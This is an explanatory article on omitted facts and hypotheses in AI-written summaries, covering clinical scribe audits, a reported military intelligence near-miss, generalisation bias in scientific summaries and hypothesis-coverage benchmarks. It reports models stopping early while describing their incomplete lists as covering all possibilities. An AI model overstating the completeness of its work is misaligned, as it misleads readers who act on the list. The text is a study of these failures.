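# Omitted hypotheses in AI summaries and how reviewers can notice what is missing

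## What it means for a report to omit a hypothesis

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write summaries, briefings and research reports that people act on. People who ask for a summary usually want to avoid reading the source documents, so they depend on what the writer includes. Such a text can mislead through a commission error, which is a false, altered or invented statement. It can also mislead through an omission, which is something it should contain for its purpose but leaves out, even if every sentence in the text is true.

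Researchers who study generated text have concentrated on commission errors, usually called hallucinations. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter describes a quick search of the papers from two 2025 conferences on language processing. At one, 96 papers mentioned hallucination and none mentioned omission; at the other, the counts were 64 and 1. Reiter suspects this is partly because omissions are harder to detect. A checker can find false statements by splitting a text into separate claims and testing each one, but to find omissions, the checker must first decide what the text should contain. For a summary, the source alone does not determine this. Unlike a translation, a summary leaves out most of its source on purpose, and restoring the unimportant parts can make it less useful.

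Omissions themselves divide into missing facts and missing hypotheses. Reiter takes an example from the work of Francesco Moramarco: a patient tells a doctor that he feels hot all the time, and the summary of the consultation leaves this out. The result could be a wrong diagnosis. This is a fact omission, an omission of something the source states, and anyone who compares the summary with a transcript can find it. Now suppose that the summary does include the complaint and offers two explanations, an infection and anxiety, but not an overactive thyroid, which commonly makes people intolerant of heat. That is a hypothesis omission, an omission of a possible explanation or outcome, whether or not any source mentions it. If nobody in the consulting room spoke of the thyroid, the transcript is no help. (If the doctor did mention it aloud, the gap is a fact omission as well.)

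### An outage with an unlisted cause

In an invented example, a company's database stops accepting connections at two in the morning, and the engineer on call asks a language model for an incident briefing. The briefing lists three possible causes: a faulty software release from the previous evening (70 percent), too many open connections (20 percent), and a failing disk (10 percent). It omits the true cause, which is an expired certificate. A certificate is a file the database uses to prove its identity to the company's other servers, and they refuse to connect after its end date.

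These three causes are the briefing's hypothesis set, the list of explanations that it considers. Their probabilities add up to 100 percent, so nothing remains for any other cause, and a reader who takes the figures at face value gives the expired certificate a probability of zero. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why that is worse than giving it a very small one:

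P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, P(E) is the overall probability of seeing the evidence, and P(H | E) is the revised probability of the hypothesis. If P(H) is zero, P(H | E) is also zero, however well the hypothesis predicts the evidence.

Suppose the engineer now finds a log line reporting that certificate verification failed. Suppose also that such a line has a 90 percent chance of appearing if the certificate has expired, and a 0.1 percent chance under each of the three listed causes. The probability of an expired certificate stays at zero. Because the line is equally unlikely under each listed cause, their probabilities also stay at 70, 20 and 10 percent. A thousand more such lines would change none of these probabilities. The only sign of a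 problem is that P(E), the overall probability of the line, is just 0.1 percent, but the formula divides by P(E), so its low value cancels out.

Statisticians call the remedy Cromwell's rule. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic and giving even absurd hypotheses a probability of about one in a million.

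One way to follow the advice is to add a catch-all entry, "something else", for every hypothesis not listed. Another is to name the missing cause, in this case the certificate. The table compares both versions with the original briefing, before and after the engineer reads the log line. The catch-all starts at 5 percent in the first version, and the certificate starts at 2 percent in the second. Each version scales down the other causes to keep the total at 100 percent.

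| Cause | As written: before → after | With a catch-all: before → after | With the certificate named: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty release | 70 → 70 | 66.5 → 11.2 | 68.6 → 3.6 |
| Too many connections | 20 → 20 | 19 → 3.2 | 19.6 → 1.0 |
| Failing disk | 10 → 10 | 9.5 → 1.6 | 9.8 → 0.5 |
| Something else | none | 5 → 84.0 | none |
| Expired certificate | none | none | 2 → 94.8 |

The catch-all column depends on a guess about how likely this log line would be if the cause were not on the list. Nobody can calculate that probability without listing the other causes. The table assumes 10 percent. If it were 1 percent, the probability of "something else" would rise only to about 34 percent, and the faulty release would still be the most likely single cause. A catch-all lets evidence lower the combined probability of the listed causes, but it doesn't help the engineer decide what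 to fix.

The argument applies only to a reader or program that treats the list as complete. An engineer who sees the words "certificate verification failed" will probably think of the certificate at once, even if the briefing doesn't mention it. But log lines are rarely that clear, and an engineer who believes the briefing may spend the first hours undoing the release and never open the log.

### Which hypotheses belong on a list

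No briefing can list every possible explanation. An outage, for example, could come from a changed firewall rule, a wrong server clock or a cut cable. Each explanation also covers more specific ones, since "a faulty release" could mean any of hundreds of different bugs. Every report would fail a standard that required listing them all, so a reviewer can more usefully ask whether the list is complete enough for a particular decision.

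One possible rule, based on ordinary expected-loss reasoning, is that a report should list a hypothesis if its probability times the loss from missing it exceeds the burden of considering it. The loss is the extra harm that follows if the hypothesis is true but not listed, and the burden is the time and attention that one more entry takes from the people who must deal with it.

In the outage, the expired certificate is a low-prior hypothesis, meaning that it seems unlikely before anyone considers the evidence at hand. We assume a prior probability of 2 percent. Considering the hypothesis takes 5 minutes. If it is correct and the team misses it, they lose 500 minutes investigating other causes before somebody thinks of it.

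- 0.02 × 500 = 10, which is more than 5, so the certificate belongs on the list.

Another hypothesis is that the nightly backup was also running and slowed the recovery. This has a 30 percent probability, but the backup ends by itself, so missing the hypothesis wastes only 10 minutes. Considering it again takes 5 minutes.

- 0.30 × 10 = 3, which is less than 5, so the backup stays off the list.

A hypothesis becomes worth listing when its probability reaches the cost divided by the loss. That threshold is 1 percent for the certificate and 50 percent for the backup, so the report should list the certificate and leave out the backup, even though the backup is fifteen times as likely. A writer who lists only the most likely explanations will therefore tend to leave out the wrong ones whenever the stakes are uneven.

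The loss from leaving out a hypothesis depends on the reader. A manager who only has to decide whether to warn customers will send the same warning whichever cause is true, so the manager loses almost nothing if the briefing leaves out the certificate, and this doesn't count as an omission. It is a serious omission for the engineer who must repair the database.

The rule also explains why a catch-all can merit an entry when none of the causes it covers would merit one alone. Suppose there are a hundred obscure causes, each with a probability of 0.05 percent, and missing any of them would lose 500 minutes. The expected loss from omitting one is a quarter of a minute, far too little to justify listing it. Together, they have a probability of 5 percent and an expected loss of 25 minutes. That justifies one entry for all of them if a single quick response covers them, such as spending five minutes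 on the full log before anyone undoes the release.

The rule depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate. Someone who puts the probability of the certificate hypothesis at 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent gets an expected loss of 2.5 minutes and leaves it out, and few people can tell those probabilities apart at two in the morning. More seriously, the rule can settle whether a hypothesis belongs in the briefing only if somebody has already thought of it.

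### Coverage, precision and false alarms

Researchers can score a list of hypotheses against the valid set, which contains all hypotheses consistent with the evidence, whether or not anyone has listed them. Suppose the model writes the briefing before the engineer has read the log, when the known facts are that the servers cannot connect, that a release went out the evening before, and that the disks report no errors. Suppose also that exactly four causes fit these facts: the release, the open connections, the certificate and a changed firewall rule. The failing disk is not in the valid set because the disks report no errors.

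Coverage, also called recall, is the share of the valid set that a list contains. The briefing has two of the four, so its coverage is 50 percent. Precision is the share of listed items that are valid. Two of the briefing's three entries are valid, so its precision is 67 percent. Raising one measure tends to lower the other. A model that listed forty causes, including all four valid ones, would reach full coverage with a precision of 10 percent, and the engineer would have forty causes to check.

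Neither measure accounts for loss. If the model replaced the failing disk with the firewall rule, coverage would rise to 75 percent and precision to 100 percent, but the briefing would still lack the one cause that brought the database down. Calculating coverage also requires knowing the valid set, which the author defines in an invented case but nobody fully knows in a real outage.

People or models who review such briefings can also be measured by their false-alarm rate, which is how often they flag a text that has nothing wrong with it. No list can include every possible hypothesis, so a text counts as sound if it includes every hypothesis worth listing. Suppose an experimenter collects 100 sound briefings and removes one important cause from 20 of them to test whether reviewers notice. Each removal is called a planted omission. A reviewer who flags 15 of the 20 damaged briefings and 16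 of the 80 sound ones has caught 75 percent of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, but more than half of the flags (16 of 31) are mistaken. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who wrote "something may be missing" on every briefing would be useless despite catching all 20 omissions.

### A false claim and an absent one

The best-known recent failure of an AI-assisted report was a commission error, and the way it was discovered shows what reviewers lack when they look for omissions. In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According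 to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and reached a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product.

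Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials discovered the error. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's report that officials "dug deeper into the report" just before the operation. They found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. Schuler writes that they looked at the underlying intelligence. Neither Schuler nor Ynet names the document that revealed the error, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The story relies on anonymous sources, including four for the plan to intercept the ship.

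Although the check came late, it was possible because the report made a definite claim about a particular cargo, and officials who doubted it could go back to the intelligence behind it. If the analyst had instead described the cargo correctly and noted that such material has a use in weapons programs, but left out its ordinary industrial use, an official who dug deeper would have found that every sentence matched the manifest. The aircraft might then have stayed in the air, because checkers have nothing to look up when a report omits a hypothesis.

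An omitted fact is easier to notice than an omitted hypothesis, but only for a checker who has the right source. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* recounts *Los Angeles Times* findings on a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in the same war. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, when the US still classed it as a naval facility. The tool that held the analyst's note was not linked to the official target database, and nobody updated the entry, although staff reviewed the building several times. The omission was in a database rather than an AI summary, but a search of the right system would have turned up the note.

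Three US senators cited both incidents in a letter that asked for investigations. They wanted standards strong enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", as quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Taken literally, that standard would allow a report that leaves out the innocent explanation of a cargo, because the report contains no error. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, comes closer to the problem because it requires analysts to include an analysis of alternatives. A reader can easily see whether a report discusses alternatives, but will find it much harder to tell whether one is missing.

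## What AI summaries and reports leave out, and how often

The best evidence on omissions comes from medicine, because auditors there can compare a text with a recording or a patient's record. Many clinics now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft a note for the medical record, which the doctor should correct before signing. In most audits of these drafts, omissions are the most common kind of error. But their reported share of all errors ranges from 23 to 86 percent, and much of that variation comes from differences in how the auditors searched for and counted errors.

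### Audits of AI-written clinical notes

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of two commercial scribes, using scripts made from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's, with one of the scribes running. The residents checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them. Omissions made up 55 of one product's 66 errors (83 percent) and 33 of the other's 61 (54 percent).

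Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five AI scribes. They graded each note against a list of the key elements that two clinicians expected it to contain. On average, the notes omitted or misreported 26 percent of the elements, and 76.3 percent of the errors were omissions. Earlier, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, gave ChatGPT-4 transcripts of the visits and a one-line request for a note. ChatGPT-4 made 23.6 errors per case, and 86.3 percent of them were omissions.

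These results are not fully independent. Anderson and colleagues reused the recordings and rubrics from the ChatGPT-4 study, and two members of the Biro team also worked on the five-scribe audit. However, a separate British team reached a similar figure. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) ran eight acted consultations through seven commercial scribes, and omissions made up 83.8 percent of the errors.

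The missing facts vary from one draft to the next. Kernberg and colleagues ran each transcript through ChatGPT-4 three times. The model reported 53 percent of the elements correctly in all three notes, and nearly 30 percent in only one or two of them. It could extract the facts in this second group but did not do so reliably, so a doctor cannot learn which facts it tends to skip. The five scribes also differed in which elements they got right. All five reported 36 percent of the elements correctly, and all five failed on only 4 percent.

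### How serious the omissions are

Most omissions do little harm. Four doctors rated the severity of the errors that Draper and colleagues found, and put 5.3 percent of the omissions in the top two of five grades, compared with 18.8 percent of the invented statements and 17.6 percent of the factual inaccuracies. But omissions were so common that they still accounted for about 60 percent of the serious errors. At those rates, 1,000 errors would include 838 omissions, about 44 of them serious, and about 160 invented or inaccurate statements, about 29 of them serious.

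Anderson and colleagues considered 13 errors capable of causing severe harm or death, and nine of them involved omissions. Two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The one error rated as potentially fatal concerned a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The doctor had ordered immediate admission and a named antibiotic at a stated dose. The note listed admission as something to be considered and antibiotics as something to start only if tests confirmed an infection, and it omitted the drug and dose. This error combines an omission with a commission error, which is one reason auditors can disagree about the share of each type.

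Doctors who use scribes in their own clinics report fewer omissions. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated 356 draft notes from their own visits. They flagged 64 drafts (18 percent) for omitting something they would have included themselves. They also flagged 41 for invented information and 33 for statements from the visit that the scribe had recorded inaccurately or attributed to the wrong person. Both are commission errors, so commission flags outnumbered omission flags by 74 to 64.

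These physicians worked from memory, a median of about four hours after the visit. Biro and colleagues point out that a false statement appears on the page, but a doctor has to recall the conversation to spot an omission. The 18 percent figure is therefore probably too low, and forgetting may partly explain why the two kinds of error seemed about equally common.

### Summaries of existing records

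Hospitals also use language models to summarise patient records. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 such summaries. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or erroneous information 5 times. Nobody searched every summary for errors, so these counts only reflect what the physicians chose to write about. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits of the tool, which ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It could handle only 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, counting both the notes and the summary, so some of the missing facts may never have reached the model. But one physician complained that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although it was in one of the summarised notes.

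Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) checked summaries more systematically in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. GPT-4 summarised doctors' notes on 100 emergency visits, and two residents independently compared each summary with its note. They found omissions in 47 percent of the summaries, invented information in 42 percent and contradictions of the note in 10 percent. The figure for inventions is inflated because the most common kind, with 15 cases, arose when GPT-4 filled gaps left where the researchers had removed identifying details from the notes. The average error scored 0.57 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, but two omissions scored 4, meaning potential for permanent harm. One of these summaries did not mention that the staff had activated the emergency procedure for a stroke.

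Longer records leave more room for omissions. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays. In their wider collection of 5,000 stays, the notes averaged 580 sentences per stay. For each summary, two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions picked out by an automated detector. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary as clinically meaningful. With candidates from a different detector, the average was 3.3. The clinicians judged only ten candidates from each detector, so these averages may not include every omission.

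### What doctors' own notes leave out

None of these figures shows that AI drafts are less complete than the notes they replace. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' notes on 53 recorded consultations with the transcripts. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way. Of the 1,030 discrepancies, 574 (56 percent) were missing facts, a share within the range for AI scribes. Many of the missing facts may not have belonged in a concise note, but the same objection applies to audits that compare AI drafts with transcripts.

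In one direct comparison, physicians rated AI drafts as more complete than manually written notes. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested a small model trained on discharge cases from their own hospital in Seoul. Six physicians wrote notes on 50 cases manually, then wrote them again by editing the model's drafts. Without knowing which text was which, three other physicians scored the unedited drafts at 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, the edited drafts at 4.23 and the manual notes at 4.03. Editing had made the drafts slightly less complete but more concise.

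The Seoul team also found omissions in six of the 50 drafts. They checked the physicians' handwritten notes for those six cases, and 21 of the 36 notes lacked the same item as the draft. Song and colleagues conclude that the missing items were probably unimportant. That is plausible, but the physicians spent a median of about 70 seconds on a handwritten note, so they may also have left out important items because they were hurried. We can't tell which explanation is right just because the model and the physicians omitted the same items.

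*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with seven primary care doctors at summarising 70 simulated patient records in about 100 words each. Doctors who rated the summaries judged GPT-4's less likely to omit important information. But they judged only 40.5 percent of GPT-4's summaries free of superfluous material, compared with 91.9 percent of the doctors' summaries. Overall, the raters slightly preferred the doctors' summaries, by 7.39 to 7.00 out of 10. They also guessed correctly who had written a summary about 90 percent of the time, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the scores.

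### How the counting method changes the count

The largest of these scribe audits has the lowest share of omissions. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. A language model flagged 5,898 possible errors in the notes as important enough to examine. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 618 errors that remained, 143 (23.1 percent) were omissions. At least one of the remaining errors appeared in 31.3 percent of the notes.

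| Audit | Notes | How errors were found | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42 | Two raters used a rubric | 86.3% |
| Draper and colleagues | 56 | Researchers compared notes with transcripts | 83.8% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70 | Clinicians used a rubric | 76.3% |
| Biro and colleagues | 44 | Residents checked notes on visits they had acted out | 83% and 54% |
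| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | Physicians rated notes on their own visits | 45% of flags |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | Models proposed errors and other models tried to refute them | 23.1% |

The share is low partly because omissions are easy to dismiss. The reviewing models had instructions to reject a proposed error whenever they could defend doing so. They could check an invented fact against the transcript, but they could nearly always argue that the note didn't need a missing fact. Of the 1,284 candidates from the search for omissions, 78 (6.1 percent) survived review, compared with 24.6 percent of proposed fabrications. At the rate for fabrications, about 316 would have survived.

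To test the effect of the instruction, Fox and colleagues had one of the models review 1,295 of the candidate errors again, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share it accepted rose from 9.3 to 79 percent. The share of sampled notes counted as containing an error was 27.8 percent under the full strict procedure and 96.5 percent under the lenient instruction. Error rates for AI notes are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reviewer's instructions. The strict standard probably undercounts errors. Two clinicians examined 13 candidates that the models had rated as important and then rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine errors.

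The instruction had much less effect on the share of omissions, which rose from 22.3 percent of accepted errors to 28.2 percent. With the other company's model under the strict instruction, the share was 33.9 percent. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method could produce a spread as wide as the one between published audits, but their experiment accounts for only part of the gap between 23 percent and 54 to 86 percent. Omissions made up 31.1 percent of all candidate errors in the sample, so a reviewer who accepted every candidate would have reported that same share. The rest of the gap must come mainly from the search for errors or from the scribes. A rubric probably steers the search towards omissions, because it lists what should be present, and an invented statement may not match any item on it. The scribes matter too, since the two products in the study by Biro and colleagues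 differed by 29 points with the same reviewers.

Two of the audits have similar omission rates when the count is of notes instead of errors. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4 percent of notes, and the physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues reported an omission in 18 percent. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the two methods have so little in common.

Auditors must also decide where in a note a fact has to appear. Of 40 sampled omissions that the models rejected, they rejected ten because the note stated the fact elsewhere. A doctor who checks only the allergy list before prescribing would still miss an allergy that appears in a paragraph about the patient's childhood.

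The number of omissions also depends on the source the AI works from. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), pharmacists wearing camera glasses recorded simulated interviews about patients' medicines. An AI scribe had to fill in 2,160 items, such as a drug's name and strength, from 100 interviews. With video and sound, it made 36 commission errors and 10 omissions. With sound alone, it made 52 commission errors and 358 omissions. The strength and form of a medicine are printed on its box, and people often do not say them aloud. An auditor who compared the sound-only notes with a transcript would have missed many of the 358 omissions, because the transcript would have had the same gaps. The format may also have helped keep omissions low with video, because the scribe had a space to fill in for every fact.

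### Scientific summaries that drop the limits of a finding

A summary can cover every topic in its source and still leave out the words that limit a claim. Suppose a paper reports that 75 percent of the patients in a trial improved, and the summary says the treatment helps patients. The summary omits what share of patients improved and that the result comes from one trial.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee looked for such changes in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from scientific and medical journals. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it made a claim about a whole category without a quantity such as "many" or "75 percent", described results in the present tense, or recommended an action. Then they compared the summaries with the originals. The most frequent change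 was the loss of a quantity, which is a fact omission. An added recommendation is a commission error, so the totals include both kinds of error.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries contained one, first when the model was asked only for a summary and then when it was also told to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
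|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models generalise more often. Newer models were not reliably better. With the simple request, Claude 2 produced 19 generalised summaries and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40, while GPT-4 Turbo produced 50 and ChatGPT-4o produced 65. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of these models in March 2025, so the figures do not describe the models of late 2026.

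For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

A broader conclusion can still be correct. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original texts and did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims. A change from "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" counts as a generalisation even if many other trials support it. Still, someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that the original claim was narrower.

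### Missing hypotheses

All these studies count omitted facts, so they can detect a missing hypothesis only if the source states it or a checker thinks of it.

AI scribes omit hypotheses that doctors say aloud. In one consultation in the audit by Fox and colleagues, the doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note recorded only the doctor's advice and no diagnosis. One of the three scribes made about 32 errors of this kind in 22 consultations. The errors occurred in both of its note formats, and the audit found none from the other two scribes, so the product's design is the likely cause. Anderson and colleagues also describe notes that didn't connect a patient's history and examination into an assessment, although the doctor had explained the suspected diagnosis and the reasoning behind it.

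Diagnoses and plans seem harder to record than measurements. In the study by Kernberg and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 correctly reported a median of 87 percent of the examination findings and test results, but only 67 percent of the elements in the assessment and plan section. The seven scribes that Draper and colleagues tested made a median of zero errors on a consultation about headaches, in which the doctor gave a clear diagnosis, and five on a consultation about a rash, in which the doctor was unsure and wanted more tests. Two consultations can't establish that the doctor's uncertainty caused the difference, and Draper and colleagues suggest hesitant or ambiguous speech as another possible explanation.

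An audit of this kind can penalise a model for supplying a hypothesis that nobody mentioned. Williams and colleagues told GPT-4 to add nothing that was absent from the doctor's note. When a summary attributed a headache to changes after surgery and the note did not, they counted this as an invention. In a consultation about prostate symptoms, four of the seven scribes in the British study suggested a diagnosis that the doctor had not proposed, typically benign enlargement of the prostate. Draper and colleagues include invented diagnoses among their examples of hallucinations. Counting such additions as errors is sensible for a medical record, which should state what the doctor concluded. Under the same rule, a briefing on the database outage would be marked down for naming the expired certificate if the engineer's notes had not mentioned it.

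## Measuring completeness when every valid hypothesis is known

If a puzzle is small enough for a computer to list every valid hypothesis, researchers can count the missing ones and calculate coverage exactly, which the clinical auditors could not do. However, these puzzles do not look much like a briefing.

### How HypoSpace scores a set of hypotheses

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark made of three kinds of puzzle. In the causal task, a model reads what happened when an experimenter disturbed parts of a system and proposes a diagram of which part affects which. In the block task, it sees stacks of blocks on a grid from above and proposes the height of each stack. In the genetic task, it reads whether parents and offspring have a trait and proposes a logical rule linking them, such as "mother AND NOT father".

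For each puzzle, a program produces the observations and lists the whole valid set. The model then makes N proposals, where N usually equals the size of the valid set. Another program checks each proposal against the observations and against the earlier proposals, so the scores don't depend on a human or AI grader. There are three of them:

- validity = proposals that fit the observations ÷ N
- uniqueness = proposals that differ from all earlier ones ÷ N
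- recovery = proposals that fit the observations and differ from all earlier ones ÷ size of the valid set

Recovery is another name for coverage. Validity is similar to precision, except that repeats of a correct hypothesis also count. Uniqueness doesn't depend on correctness, so a model could score 100 percent on it with answers that are all different but wrong.

The paper describes the proposals as independent samples from a fixed prompt, but in its task description, the model receives its earlier proposals. A model that picked evenly among 27 valid hypotheses without access to its earlier picks would repeat some by chance and cover only about 64 percent of them in 27 tries. Three models scored above 95 percent on puzzles of that size, so they almost certainly received their earlier answers. Their repeats on larger puzzles are therefore harder to attribute to chance.

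### A causal puzzle worked by hand

Suppose a company runs three services, A, B and C, and an arrow from A to B means that B fails whenever A fails. An engineer stops A, and both B and C fail. HypoSpace's causal diagrams cannot contain loops, so no arrow can lead back into A. The possible diagrams then depend on how B and C are related:

- If there is no arrow between B and C, A needs an arrow to each of them. That gives one diagram.
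- If an arrow runs from B to C, A needs an arrow to B, and a direct arrow from A to C is optional. That gives two.
- If an arrow runs from C to B, A needs an arrow to C, and a direct arrow from A to B is optional. That gives two more.

The valid set therefore has five members, and the model gets five proposals. Suppose it makes these:

| Proposal | Fits the observation? | Differs from earlier ones? |
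|---|---|---|
| A→B, A→C | yes | yes |
| A→B, B→C | yes | yes |
| A→B, A→C | yes | no |
| A→B, B→C | yes | no |
| A→B | no | yes |

Validity is 80 percent, uniqueness is 60 percent and coverage is 40 percent. Someone who checked only whether each proposal fits would learn that one proposal in five is wrong, but not that three of the five valid diagrams are missing.

Further experiments shrink the valid set but may never reduce it to one diagram. If the engineer also stops B and finds that C fails, two diagrams remain, A→B→C with and without a direct arrow from A to C. Stopping C would not distinguish between them, because nothing depends on C in either.

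### What the models covered

Chen, Lin and colleagues tested seven models, in versions dating from May 2024 (GPT-4o) to August 2025 (GPT-5). The table gives each model's average percentage coverage at the easy, medium and hard levels. The causal puzzles had four, five and six parts at those levels, respectively. The hard block puzzles had 27 valid answers, and the hard genetic puzzles allowed the widest range of logical rules.

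| Model | Causal | Blocks | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 100 / 99.2 | 100 / 100 / 98.8 | 100 / 72.3 / 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 100 / 99.2 | 100 / 100 / 95.1 | 100 / 72.3 / 47.4 |
| Grok-4 | 100 / 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 100 / 99.8 | 89.3 / 50.8 / 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.2 / 92.5 / 79.5 | 96.3 / 98.9 / 85.2 | 82.9 / 53.9 / 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 77.5 / 65.4 / 51.1 | 100 / 78.1 / 48.7 | 69.9 / 48.4 / 23.8 |
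| GPT-4o | 60.9 / 38.3 / 6.7 | 59.3 / 30.7 / 14.3 | 38.1 / 27.3 / 14.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.0 / 17.6 / 2.3 | 18.5 / 8.9 / 6.0 | 29.0 / 14.9 / 11.0 |

Three models did almost perfectly on the causal and block puzzles, so the team gave them larger ones. On causal puzzles with 160 valid diagrams, every proposal was valid, but coverage fell to 71 percent for GPT-5, 72 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 percent for Grok-4. GPT-5 missed about 46 diagrams only because it repeated others. On block puzzles with 125 valid answers, the three models covered between 65 and 79 percent, again with no invalid proposals.

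Models with similar validity rates can differ widely in coverage. On the hard genetic puzzles, 68 percent of GPT-4o's proposals fitted the observations, slightly more than GPT-5's 65 percent, but GPT-4o covered only 14 percent of the valid set while GPT-5 covered 48 percent. GPT-4o lost coverage mainly by repeating proposals, while the stronger models lost it through both repeats and invalid rules.

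The limit on proposals makes the test strict, since a single repeat or mistake rules out full coverage. But tripling the limit on the hard genetic puzzles did not help much. Coverage rose by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 and fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Models also stopped too early when they could choose how many hypotheses to give. On one genetic puzzle with 40 valid rules, GPT-4o found 9, Grok-4 found 22 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23. Chen, Lin and colleagues searched the models' explanations for stock phrases giving a reason for stopping. GPT-4o's explanation described its list as covering all the possibilities, and the other two described theirs as covering enough. A claim of completeness at the end of an AI-written list is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

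One case used real data on six yeast genes that help move material around the cell. The team had records of whether the yeast survived when researchers disabled each gene alone (six results) or in pairs (seven results). A program listed the logical rules that fitted every result. GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered all of these rules, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 85.7 percent, and the other three models produced no valid rules.

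This case supports less than the paper's introduction suggests. Every score is a multiple of one seventh, so there were probably seven valid hypotheses, not the more than 100 that the introduction mentions. The larger number may describe the set before the results for pairs narrowed it. The models also didn't show the same mode collapse as in the artificial puzzles, although the introduction says they did. Two had perfect scores, two missed one hypothesis, and three failed because their rules contradicted the data.

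All seven models are more than a year old, so the percentages are poor estimates for the models of late 2026. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, provide more recent evidence from six models whose weights anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4. Their main puzzles assign five items to five places and have two, four or six valid solutions. They asked each model for any valid solution 32 times, in separate requests. Each model strongly favoured one solution, and any two models had the same favourite on 63 to 91 percent of the puzzles, compared with about 30 percent by chance. Asking a second model would therefore often have produced no new solution.

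In puzzles with six solutions, the least common one appeared in only 4 to 10 percent of replies from the three models Hou and Tang studied most closely. When they added facts that ruled out every other solution, those models found it at least 95 percent of the time. This shows that a hypothesis can be missing from a model's answers even though the model can produce it. It doesn't show that a model considered the solution and set it aside, because the extra facts also made the puzzle easier.

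Hou and Tang measure breadth as well as coverage, because a user who asks once gets one answer. If a puzzle has B solutions and q is the share of valid replies that give a particular solution, then

breadth = 1 ÷ (B × the sum of q² over all solutions)

Suppose a puzzle has four solutions, and a model gives one of them in 29 of 32 replies and each of the others once. Its coverage is 100 percent, but its breadth is only 30 percent. If it gave all four equally often, its breadth would also be 100 percent.

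### Judging one item and listing them all

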